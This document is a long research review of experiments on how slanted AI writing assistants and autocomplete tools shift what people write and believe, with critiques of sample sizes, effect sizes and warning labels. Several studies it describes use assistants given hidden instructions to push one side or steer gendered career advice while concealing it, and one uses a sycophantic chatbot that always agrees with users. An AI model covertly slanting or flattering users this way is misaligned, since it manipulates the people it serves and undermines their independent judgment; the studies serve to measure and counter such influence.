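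The "negative" suggestions were close to neutral, however. A sentiment classifier gave them an average score of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the positive ones. The experiment therefore shows little about what hostile suggestions would do. It also had no reviews written without suggestions, so it can't show how far either keyboard moved people from what they would have written alone.

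The same check showed that the phrases the software offered before any skewing did not differ significantly in sentiment from the positively skewed ones. This is awkward for makers of ordinary keyboards, because it means the default suggestions were already close in sentiment to those that produced the warmer reviews.

Arnold looked for the source of this lean. Online reviews are mostly favourable, so the researchers had trained the software on equal numbers of Yelp reviews at each rating from one to five stars. They cut existing reviews off at some point and had crowd workers compare the suggested phrase with what the reviewer had written next. At the start of a sentence, the workers judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 cases. In the middle of a sentence, they judged it more positive in 112 of the 184 cases where they saw a difference. Single-word suggestions showed no clear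 lean.

It isn't clear why balancing the training reviews by star rating didn't balance the sentiment of the suggested phrases. Negative reviews are longer on average, so if anything they made up more of the training text. One possible explanation is that even one-star reviews include friendly phrases such as "a friend recommended this to me", and some give the good points before the complaint. At the start of a sentence, when writers are deciding what to say next, the suggestions fit low-rated reviews least well.

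Participants had mixed feelings about the suggestions, which the researchers called "shortcuts" so that nobody would take them as instructions. Some said they saved time, while others found them distracting or generic. Several said the tone didn't match what they were trying to write, and one said, "at times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing." Overall, people made more favourable comments about the positively skewed phrases. These remarks are weak evidence of how many people would notice a slant unprompted, because the researchers asked after each review how the tone of the shortcuts compared with the experience. People also gave the places slightly more stars after writing than before, by 0.27 with the positive skew and 0.10 with the negative, but that difference could easily be chance.

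Most of the writers in a small pilot noticed the slant. Bhat, Agashe and Joshi (2021), in *How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?*, had six people review films with suggestions from versions of GPT-2 trained on positive reviews, negative reviews or both. One writer complained that whenever they wrote something negative, the suggestions would usually "try to cover it up". The writers still accepted phrases that were "more or less" what they meant, often deleted them later, and tended to deny that the bias had affected them. They may have been right, because when other people read the reviews and guessed the writers' ratings, their average guesses were never off by more than 0.7 points, and the errors didn't lean in the direction of the suggestions. Six writers are too few to settle the matter, but people can evidently notice a slant and keep using the tool.

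### What happens at the pause

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked more closely at how people respond to slanted suggestions as they write. They had 19 people in the United States and Britain write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant whose suggestions either favoured or criticised it. Straight afterwards, an interviewer replayed each person's whole session, including every suggestion, and paused at key points to ask what they had been thinking. A replay helps people remember better than a questionnaire does, though they can still make up reasons afterwards.

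The interviews suggest that the assistant influences writers before they accept any of its text. Its suggestions appeared when a writer paused for about two seconds, often while working out the next sentence. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another began typing fast to keep the assistant from interrupting. Bhat and colleagues call it attention capture when writers turn from working out their own view to deciding whether they agree with the suggested sentence.

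Participants often accepted a suggestion because they broadly agreed with it, even when they would have said something else. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". The suggestions brought up fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which this person had planned to discuss. Good prose also made people more willing to accept suggestions, and some took it as a sign of expertise. One participant read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing the Tab key before reaching the end of the sentence.

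People edited the suggestions they accepted. They shortened them, changed "however" to "but", or added an example from their lives, but usually left the main point alone. A guest who accepts "the breakfast was excellent" may go on to describe the eggs honestly, but might never have mentioned them without the suggestion. Suggestions sometimes influenced people even when they rejected them. One participant, who disliked social media and had been given an assistant with favourable suggestions about it, spent part of the essay arguing against those suggestions, so they affected the essay's topics without changing the participant's stance.

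### Topics that spread without being copied

To see whether this happened on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analysed the logs of Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, which used the same question and had a control group. They kept 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions. A language model labelled each stretch of text and each suggestion with whichever of 20 topics it touched on, such as loneliness or access to news.

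The timings are consistent with people spending much of the session reading. On average, assisted writers took 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner. They had a suggestion on the screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers calculated that the control group's pauses would have brought up suggestions for only 72 seconds, so the assisted writers probably spent at least 40 or so extra seconds considering the suggestions.

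The topics the assistants suggested most often also appeared in the essays. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text in the essays written with it. People using the favourable assistant wrote more about keeping in touch with friends and connecting with the wider world. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

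Copying explains part of this. To look for influence beyond copying, Bhat and colleagues examined only the words people typed themselves. The odds of a topic appearing anywhere in an essay (the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 3.97 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on that topic. The odds of it appearing in the writer's own words were 1.65 times as high.

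Suppose that 20 per cent of people would write about loneliness without seeing a suggestion on it. That is odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of 0.99, or a chance of about 50 per cent. If the 20 per cent counted only text that people typed themselves, multiplying the odds by 1.65 would raise it to about 29 per cent. The effect on people's own words is therefore much smaller, though still large enough to matter if millions of people use the same assistant. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it in the essay, about two of them typed by the writer.

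These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. It based its suggestions on what the person had already typed, so someone who had begun to write about loneliness was more likely to see a suggestion about loneliness. Some topics are also popular with nearly everyone, so they would appear in both suggestions and essays even if neither influenced the other. Bhat and colleagues say the work is "not strictly causal".

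The differences between the groups are better evidence because writers were randomly assigned. However, the researchers dropped incomplete recordings and sessions with unusual timings, which removed about 17 per cent of the assisted writers but only 9 per cent of the control group. If the assistant caused some of the unusual timings, the remaining groups may not be quite comparable. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in topics, which was in the expected direction for both assistants.

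### Why the writers felt in control

Participants mostly still felt strongly in control, pointing out that they could reject, edit or delete anything. One was sure they had not been influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." Another conceded that their essay had drifted from an originally neutral stance, but was comfortable with that because the changes would have been easy to undo.

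The writers were right that they could reject any sentence, but they had no say in which sentences the assistant suggested. If an assistant offers ten true criticisms of social media and no benefits, a fair-minded writer can approve every one and end up with a lopsided essay. The writer's decisions feel independent because each one is, when considered separately. Bhat and colleagues compare this to the theory that newspapers influence what people think about more than what they think.

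This may be why being aware of slant offers limited protection here. A writer can see that a suggestion is negative, judge it correct and accept it without considering what else they could say. Watching the replay did help some participants, though few people ever see a recording of themselves writing. The participant who had intended to write about the benefits remarked afterwards that the suggestions had been "geared towards" a few particular harms.

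The assistants in this study were designed to be openly one-sided and to interrupt often, so a commercial product would probably have a weaker effect. Bhat and colleagues recommend that assistants suggest text at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and show suggestions that might change the topic off to the side, where writers can consult them when they choose.

### Suggestions that work against a habit

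A developer might hope to use suggestions to steer people away from a slant rather than towards one. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) tested this with gender stereotypes. They analysed 2,865 very short stories by 414 people, who continued openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday" on a simulated phone keyboard. Seventy-four people wrote without suggestions. The other 340 got up to three single-word suggestions at a time from a Llama 2 model. The researchers instructed the model either to follow a stereotype, for example by making the doctor a man, or to go against it. They gave each of the 340 both kinds of suggestion over seven stories, to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

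The table shows how many characters of the stereotypical gender people wrote for each character of the other gender. In the two wedding stories, the stereotypical choice was a partner of the opposite sex.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
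| Joe's partner | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's partner | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference to any of the five. The ratio for the president more than doubled, but this was not significant because so few people in either group wrote about a woman. Suggesting a male president could change little when nearly everyone already wrote about one.

Counter-stereotypical suggestions had more effect, but they never led writers to make most characters counter-stereotypical. Writers also overrode them more often. In the detective story, people were significantly less likely to accept a word that would make the character a woman than one that would make the character a man. Baumler and Daumé conclude that removing bias from a model is only a partial remedy. They estimate that for 26 per cent of the detectives to be women, about the real share in the United States,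 the keyboard would have to suggest a woman in 52 per cent of stories. This estimate assumes that the share of women rises linearly between the two extremes they tested.

Calling the effect "partial" may understate it. Among detectives whose gender was clear, the share of women rose from about 13 per cent without suggestions to 42 per cent with counter-stereotypical ones, and the share of women among doctors rose from 14 to 45 per cent. Those are large changes for a keyboard that suggested single words, which showed no clear lean in Arnold's tests. But the writers were making up a character and had no stake in the character's gender, so they had less reason to resist the suggestions than a hotel guest with a real complaint.

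### A study that found no carry-over

Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, looked for the same kind of influence and didn't find it. They collected German peer reviews of business plans from 231 students in five groups. Three groups got sentence suggestions from versions of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A fourth got advice on things like sentence length from an older kind of program, and the fifth wrote without help. The researchers measured whether particular words appeared more often near male terms than near female ones. All groups scored close to zero, and those with language-model suggestions did not differ significantly from the group without help.

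The same tests found no gender bias in the suggestions, so this result can't show whether biased suggestions affect people's writing, though researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that they don't. The GPT-2 model linked careers with male names in its internal representation of words, but that link didn't appear in the sentences it suggested. Wambsganss and colleagues also acknowledge that the task, a case about ski instruction, gave students little occasion to write about gender. With 40 to 50 people in each of the online groups, the comparison could reliably have detected only a fairly large effect (d of about 0.6). The study does show that bias inside a model need not reach its users, which is a good reason to test the output as well as the model.

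Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again in *Contaminated Collaboration*, after first checking that their assistant was biased. They gave each of 123 students a short biography of a fictional graduate and asked for a career plan. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a neutral chatbot, and some used a chatbot with hidden instructions to recommend stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women without mentioning that it was doing so.

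A classifier then counted the sentences in each plan that described the graduate as independent, ambitious or successful, as opposed to warm and cooperative. When students wrote alone, the share of such sentences was 11.7 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and 24.2 with the biased one. Plans the biased chatbot wrote without students had a gap of 34.3 points, which suggests that students left much of its slant in place when they edited. Nearly all of the change was in the plans for women, which described the graduate in these terms less often, while plans for men stayed about the same.

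Here the slant clearly did carry over into what the students wrote, but each combination of assistant and gender had only about 20 plans, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The students also had to send the chatbot at least three messages and could have it draft whole passages, which is much more exposure than inline suggestions of a few words provide.

### Telling writers that the assistant has values

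If writers rarely ask what an assistant leaves out, telling them in advance that it has a point of view might help. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested this with 149 people in India and the United States in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. Participants wrote two short texts, such as a description of a favourite festival or a request for two weeks' leave, while GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. Before they began, three of the four groups saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", such as the importance it gave to family, work and religion. The researchers had made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll.

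Reliance is the share of the final text that came from the assistant. It was 36 per cent in the group that saw no chart and 24 per cent in the group that saw the chart at the start. Across all three groups that saw a chart, reliance was 20 per cent lower on average, but only the drop from 36 to 24 per cent was statistically significant. Seeing a chart didn't significantly reduce the share of suggestions that people accepted.

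There are two reasons to doubt even the significant result. First, the group without a chart answered a survey about their own values before writing, while the group with the largest drop answered it afterwards, and answering such questions might itself change how people write. A third group answered the survey, saw the chart and then wrote, which makes it the fairer comparison, and its drop was not significant. Second, the statistical test appears to treat each person's two texts as if different people had written them. If the amount of copying in the two texts were even moderately correlated, at 0.5 for example, the result would narrowly miss the threshold that Gao and colleagues set.

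The evidence on originality is also mixed. The researchers measured how similar texts on the same subject were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Texts by people who saw the chart first were less alike than texts by people who saw no chart, at 0.46 against 0.53. Texts from the other two groups that saw a chart were more alike than the no-chart texts, at 0.58 and 0.60.

Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values the chart listed, so people couldn't have found the slant it described in them. If the chart did make people more cautious, they were presumably reacting to the general idea that an AI has a point of view. A notice saying so would be easy to add to any writing tool, but it might put people off an even-handed assistant as much as a slanted one.

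## Opinionated writing assistants and what their users notice

People can write things they don't believe, so a slanted essay doesn't prove that its writer's opinion has changed. In their 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues measured both the slant of the essays and the writers' opinions. Most people who had used the slanted assistant said its suggestions were balanced. A larger study, published in March 2026 by a team with some of the same members, found similar results on five other topics, and warnings didn't seem to help.

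### The social media experiment

The 1,506 participants saw a page that looked like a Reddit discussion and had to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers picked a topic on which people have mixed views but are usually willing to reconsider. About a third of the participants wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that either favoured or criticised social media. When these assisted writers paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared letter by letter. They could accept it one word at a time with the Tab key.

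With only one hidden instruction, GPT-3's suggestions began to follow participants who argued strongly against the intended side. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on the intended side. With both instructions, 86 per cent of the full sentences the model suggested took that side. The researchers also tried training the model further, which gave less consistent results.

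In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 per cent that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical one were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are most likely odds ratios. Doubling the odds would raise the 28 per cent to about 44 per cent and the 38 per cent to about 55 per cent.

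Haste doesn't seem to explain the assistant's whole effect, though paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole, with the rest a mixture. The assistant shifted the writing of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.29 for everyone. Among people who took four to six minutes, the shift was still 0.20 (d = 0.34), though slow writers may differ from fast ones in other ways.

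In a survey after the writing task, 35 per cent of the control group said that social media is good for society and 33 per cent said that it isn't. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45 per cent said that it is good. Across all possible answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by a d of 0.22 and the critical one by 0.19. Both are less than half the effect on the essays, so a good deal of what people wrote did not show up in their stated opinions.

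Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and tried to oblige, but when asked about the study's purpose, only about 14 per cent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The team later repeated the experiment on another topic and again found that the assistants swayed people, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence latent persuasion. A model produces some opinions more often than others, which makes those opinions easier to express. Unlike ordinary persuasion, in which somebody composes a message to convince an audience, this can happen without anyone intending it. The researchers compare it to how default options affect people's choices. But a person filling in a form can see which box is already ticked, while a writer can't see which suggestions the model didn't make.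 AIhub quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

### Who saw the slant

Jakesch and colleagues divided the assistants' users by whether the assistant's side matched the view they said they had held before the task.

| Answer | Assistant agreed with the user | Assistant disagreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions were not "reasonable and balanced" | 10% | 30% |
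| Assistant "inspired or changed" the user's thinking and argument | 34% | about 20% |

People who disagreed with the assistant were three times as likely to report an imbalance as those who agreed, but less likely to think it had influenced them. This is plausible, because people notice missing arguments more easily when they hold those arguments themselves, and those who agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its text. Even among those who disagreed, more than half called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and only 15 per cent said the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

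The difference between 10 and 30 per cent may be exaggerated. The assistants had changed how people reported their earlier views, so some who at first disagreed with the assistant were probably counted as agreeing with it. If those people also hadn't noticed the slant, the error lowered the 10 per cent figure and raised the 30 per cent figure.

A bigger problem is that the answers are hard to interpret. The question combines "reasonable" with "balanced", so the survey may have missed some people who saw the slant and counted some who didn't. No group used an even-handed assistant, so nobody knows how many people would have called that unbalanced too. If a quarter of users would complain about any assistant that sometimes contradicted them, most of the 30 per cent would be expressing disagreement rather than detecting a slant.

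Some users may also have seen a fairly mixed set of suggestions. When the model completed a participant's sentence, 19 per cent of its suggestions contained arguments for both sides. Researchers could test more clearly whether users notice a slant by asking which side the suggestions favoured, if either, and counting only correct answers. They could ask people who had used an even-handed assistant the same question.

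The question about influence cannot show whether the users whose opinions changed were aware of it. The share of people who said that social media is good was 10 percentage points higher with the favourable assistant than without one, so at least one in ten of its users must have given that answer because of the assistant. Between 20 and 34 per cent of users said that an assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, and they could include everyone whose opinion changed or none of them. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of the assistant's influence. That conclusion is fairly safe for the essays, where the effect was larger, but less so for opinions.

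### Five more topics, with earlier opinions on record

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) dealt with some of these weaknesses in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

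In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all designed to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. A survey afterwards included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

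Converting the shift of nearly half a point to an effect size makes it easier to compare with the earlier result. The standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be more than about 2, so d is at least about 0.2. If the standard deviation was 1.2, d would be almost 0.4. The assistant therefore had at least as much effect on opinions as the one in the social media experiment, and perhaps twice as much.

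In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. People who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier answers towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not.

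The suggestions openly took a side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Yet roughly three-quarters of participants with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This wording, also used in 2023, is still ambiguous, since a person might well find a constitutional argument reasonable. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, according to Dolan.

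### People who accepted nothing

About 30 per cent of the assistant's users didn't accept a single suggested word, and neither did about a quarter of those in the social media experiment. Dolan reports that these people's opinions shifted too. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, put it a little differently to Dolan, saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could describe an average that includes people whose opinions didn't change. If the overall shift was 0.45 points and 30 per cent of users didn't change their opinions, the rest would have needed to shift by only about 0.64 points on average.

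A separate analysis of people who accepted no suggestions would also need care. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who rejected every pro-testing suggestion probably included many critics of testing. Comparing them with the whole control group could hide a real shift, because they would have started further from the assistant's position. The second experiment allows a fairer comparison, because each person also gave an earlier answer.

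Williams-Ceci offers three explanations for the effect, which make different predictions about whether these people changed their views. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. A person who opposes fracking and has just written in its favour can relieve the discomfort by reporting a milder view. The second is self-perception theory, which holds that people partly work out what they think by observing what they do. Someone with no firm view on fracking might look back at a favourable paragraph they wrote and conclude that they support it. The third is biased scanning, in which the task brings one side's arguments to mind and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when the survey begins.

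The table shows what each explanation predicts for someone who rejected every suggestion. The last row adds a simpler possibility, that people learned from the arguments.

| Explanation | Their own essay still leaned the assistant's way | Their own essay did not lean |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Shift, if the essay conflicts with their earlier view | No shift |
| Self-perception | Shift, mainly if they had no firm view | No shift |
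| Biased scanning | Shift | Shift, if the suggestions stayed in mind |
| Learning from arguments | Shift | Shift, if the arguments convinced them |

People who reject the assistant's suggestions can still write a slanted essay. Bhat and colleagues found that people were more likely to write about a topic in their own words once the assistant had raised it. A shift in opinion among people who accepted nothing would therefore fit all four explanations. A better test would look only at those whose essays also stayed close to their earlier opinions. If their opinions shifted too, dissonance and self-perception can't fully explain the effect.

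Bhat and colleagues' interviews give some support to biased scanning. One writer found the suggestions convincing about the drawbacks of social media and said, "I started thinking less about the pros". But two others said that suggestions they disagreed with made them want to argue back. People who argue back are rehearsing their own side, so biased scanning might predict that they would move away from the assistant's position. An average over everyone who rejected the suggestions could hide movement in both directions.

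Bhat and colleagues propose self-persuasion as a further explanation. People tend to be more influenced by arguments they develop themselves than by ones they hear from others. A writer who accepts a general claim about loneliness and adds a story about a cousin has developed part of the argument. This would explain why editing a suggestion does so little to protect writers from its influence, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

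### Does it matter that writers feel free to refuse?

Free choice is important in the traditional account of cognitive dissonance. A student whose teacher orders them to defend a view can blame the teacher for the essay, so they have no inconsistency to resolve. Users of writing assistants feel free to reject any suggestion, so on this account they should be especially prone to changing their minds.

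Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the role of choice with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. The experiment they used as their model had only ten people per group and found a very large effect (d = 2.4). In most of the laboratories, students wrote in favour of raising tuition fees, which they generally opposed. The researchers told some students to write the essay and reminded others that they could refuse. A third group wrote about a neutral topic.

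Students who argued for higher fees became more favourable to them than those who wrote the neutral essay. But students who had a choice did not change significantly more than students who didn't. Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the first finding "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. However, self-perception and biased scanning explain that finding equally well, and the second finding counts against the prediction that most clearly distinguishes dissonance from those two explanations.

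The first result is more useful for understanding writing assistants because it shows that writing one side of an argument can change the writer's opinion even without AI. The students knew which side they were defending, so the change doesn't seem to require that people miss the slant. This makes it less surprising that warnings about slant did little.

### Learning from good arguments

Perhaps people changed their minds because the assistant gave them good reasons. Someone who had never connected the death penalty with the Eighth Amendment, and now opposes the death penalty on those grounds, has arguably learned something. Calling this covert manipulation would be unfair, even if the assistant gave only one side.

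Jakesch and colleagues doubted that good arguments from the assistant explained the whole effect. They argued that such arguments would change people's views gradually, whereas participants' essays leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence. This isn't strong evidence, because the analysis tracks what people wrote, not what they believed. An assistant that supplies part of the first sentence can slant it immediately, even if the writer's opinion changes later or not at all. The researchers also pointed to participants' lack of awareness, but people can learn from an argument without thinking of the source as biased.

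The fixed list in the 2026 study is a better test. Reading the arguments in a list was less effective than meeting them while writing, so their content alone doesn't explain the effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant works partly by getting people to put its views into their own writing. Choi Kiyeong, a former engineering professor at Seoul National University, found this comparison more interesting than the basic effect, because eloquent people easily persuade others anyway, according to a Science and Media Center of Korea interview reported in Asia Business Daily's *When Using AI Writing Tools, User Attitudes Tend to Align*.

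The comparison with the list can be interpreted in other ways, however. People read the list before they began writing, so they could skim it and had more time to forget it before the survey. The assistant's suggestions appeared one at a time when the person paused to think, and continued the sentence they were writing. People may have absorbed more of the same arguments from the suggestions than from the list.

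The two main claims about the study are also in some tension. If people's opinions change because they put slanted views into their own writing, those who accepted no suggestions should shift less. If seeing the suggestions is enough, it is harder to say what writing adds. Both could be true to some extent. Researchers could test this by showing a second group the suggestions each writer received, at the same moments, as they watched the essay take shape without writing anything. Any difference in opinion change between writers and watchers would then have to come from the writing.

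Even if learning explained the whole effect, the result would still matter. A person who hears five good arguments for fracking and none against has learned something true but has a poor basis for judging the issue. Learning would make the influence easier to understand and suggest a different remedy, supplying the missing arguments.

### Why the warnings may have failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others about it right after they finished. Neither measure significantly reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the warnings to work, partly because similar ones had reduced belief in misinformation.

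News reports differ on what the warnings said. Science News compares them to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation. But Naaman and Williams-Ceci both say they warned people about bias. The difference matters because a warning about errors could backfire. To resist a true but one-sided suggestion, people have to think of what it leaves out. Someone who instead checked whether the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment would find that it does, and might then trust the assistant more.

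The non-significant result doesn't show that the warnings had no effect, although Scientific American quotes Naaman as saying that "nothing helped". Suppose the researchers divided the 1,097 people evenly into four groups of about 274: no assistant, assistant only, assistant with a warning beforehand, and assistant with an explanation afterwards. Suppose also that the assistant shifted opinions by 0.4 standard deviations, and that people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7. The experiment would then have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of about 0.17 standard deviations, or more than two-fifths of the shift. It would probably have detected a warning that halved the assistant's influence, but not one that cut it by a quarter.

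Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner, which stayed on the screen, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot less and rated it as slightly less objective, but the banner did not significantly change how sure they were that they had been in the right.

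The estimated reduction was d = 0.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered, so their data can't rule out a reduction that is meaningful by their own standard, and the paper's title is a little too definite. Still, the warning clearly raised awareness of the slant more than it reduced the influence. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, likewise report that writers preferred AI-assisted text even after learning how it distorted readers' impressions of them.

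In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to promote a policy. Without any notice, the conversation shifted opinions by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI changed this shift by an estimated 0.06 points. The data ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points either way, the limit the researchers had set in advance for a difference small enough to ignore. At least 98 per cent of people knew they were talking to an AI with or without the label, so it gave them almost no new information. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found no significant effect from an AI label on written policy messages, although nearly 95 per cent of people who saw an authorship label believed it.

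A more specific notice cut the shift by about half, to 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might need to appear alongside the suggestions, but Ibrahim and colleagues' banner was visible throughout the conversation and didn't reliably help. Naming the side and the method may matter more than timing. A writing assistant could carry a similar notice, such as "This assistant has instructions to argue for standardised testing." It might work less well there, because a writer judging one sentence at a time may not see the assistant as an opponent. An operator hiding a slant also wouldn't want to display such a notice.

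As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI for help. This seems sensible because the writers in the interviews often dropped their own line of thought to read a suggestion, though none of these experiments tested the precaution.

### A strong slant and a short session

Both studies used assistants that argued for one side nearly all the time, and both measured opinions soon after a single writing session. Nobody knows whether the shift lasts a week. Jakesch and colleagues, defending the ethics of their experiment, judged that the change was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. Naaman told Science News that a biased model could change the outcome of an election, since "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". For that to happen, the shift would have to last until polling day and affect votes as well as survey answers, and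 neither study shows this.

The effect on opinions could be larger with repeated use, and it would be smaller if the slant were weaker. In the social media experiment, the intended side led the other by at least 80 percentage points in its share of full suggestions. An assistant that split its suggestions 60 to 40 would have a lead of 20 points. If the effect is proportional to this lead, it would fall from a d of 0.2 to about 0.05. An experiment would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, more than four times the number in the entire social media experiment.

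## What writers approve when AI rewrites their opinions

Most writing assistants have no hidden instruction to take a side, so any slant they add is a default one. People often ask them for a whole paragraph instead of accepting suggestions phrase by phrase, and they can correct any slant before anyone else sees the text. In the largest study of this kind of help, Röttger and colleagues had 2,939 British adults write about politics with and without AI. The writers could edit the AI's paragraphs as much as they liked but mostly left them unchanged, even though the paragraphs changed readers' impressions of who the writers were and what they believed.

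### Few edits and a clear preference

In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A chat model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT) then wrote its own paragraph using only the rating, only the bullet points or only the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

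Writers made edits in only 23 per cent of cases. The typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical to the original, or a change of about five words in a paragraph of 120. Even when the model had received only the rating and had to supply every reason itself, writers changed fewer than 30 per cent of the paragraphs. Someone who rated their support for a policy at 80 could therefore endorse arguments they had never thought of.

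The writers preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of cases and their own in 16 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own words.

### What readers saw

A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities, with about ten readers for each paragraph. The researchers didn't mention AI to them. A later study brought the total to 11,091 readers. Röttger and colleagues wanted to measure only text that people might really send, so they left out cases where writers preferred their own version and included any edits the writers had made.

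AI shifted all 29 ratings. On scales from 0 to 100, it made writers seem a little over 4 points more extreme in their opinions, more than 7 points more confident, nearly 10 points more optimistic and about 3 points less angry. The largest change, about 23 points, was in how informative the paragraphs seemed. The tone became more agreeable, but the stance also became stronger, which a sentiment score alone would not have shown.

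Readers also pictured a more privileged person. The odds of their placing the writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as high with AI. If half of readers would otherwise have placed a writer above a certain level of education, about 83 per cent would do so with AI. The odds of seeming to have a higher income, or to be a native English speaker, were roughly four times as high. The odds of seeming White rose only slightly, by a factor of 1.1.

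These are moderate effects for any one writer. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings was 24 points for people's own paragraphs and 20.5 for the AI versions, so the shift in confidence was about a third of a standard deviation. AI also made the writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities, including confidence, as the smaller standard deviation for the AI versions shows.

The researchers compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves on the same questions, and the impressions were less accurate when AI had helped. Without this comparison, these changes couldn't be called distortions, because a hurried writer might well sound less sure than they are, and the AI's version could then give the truer picture.

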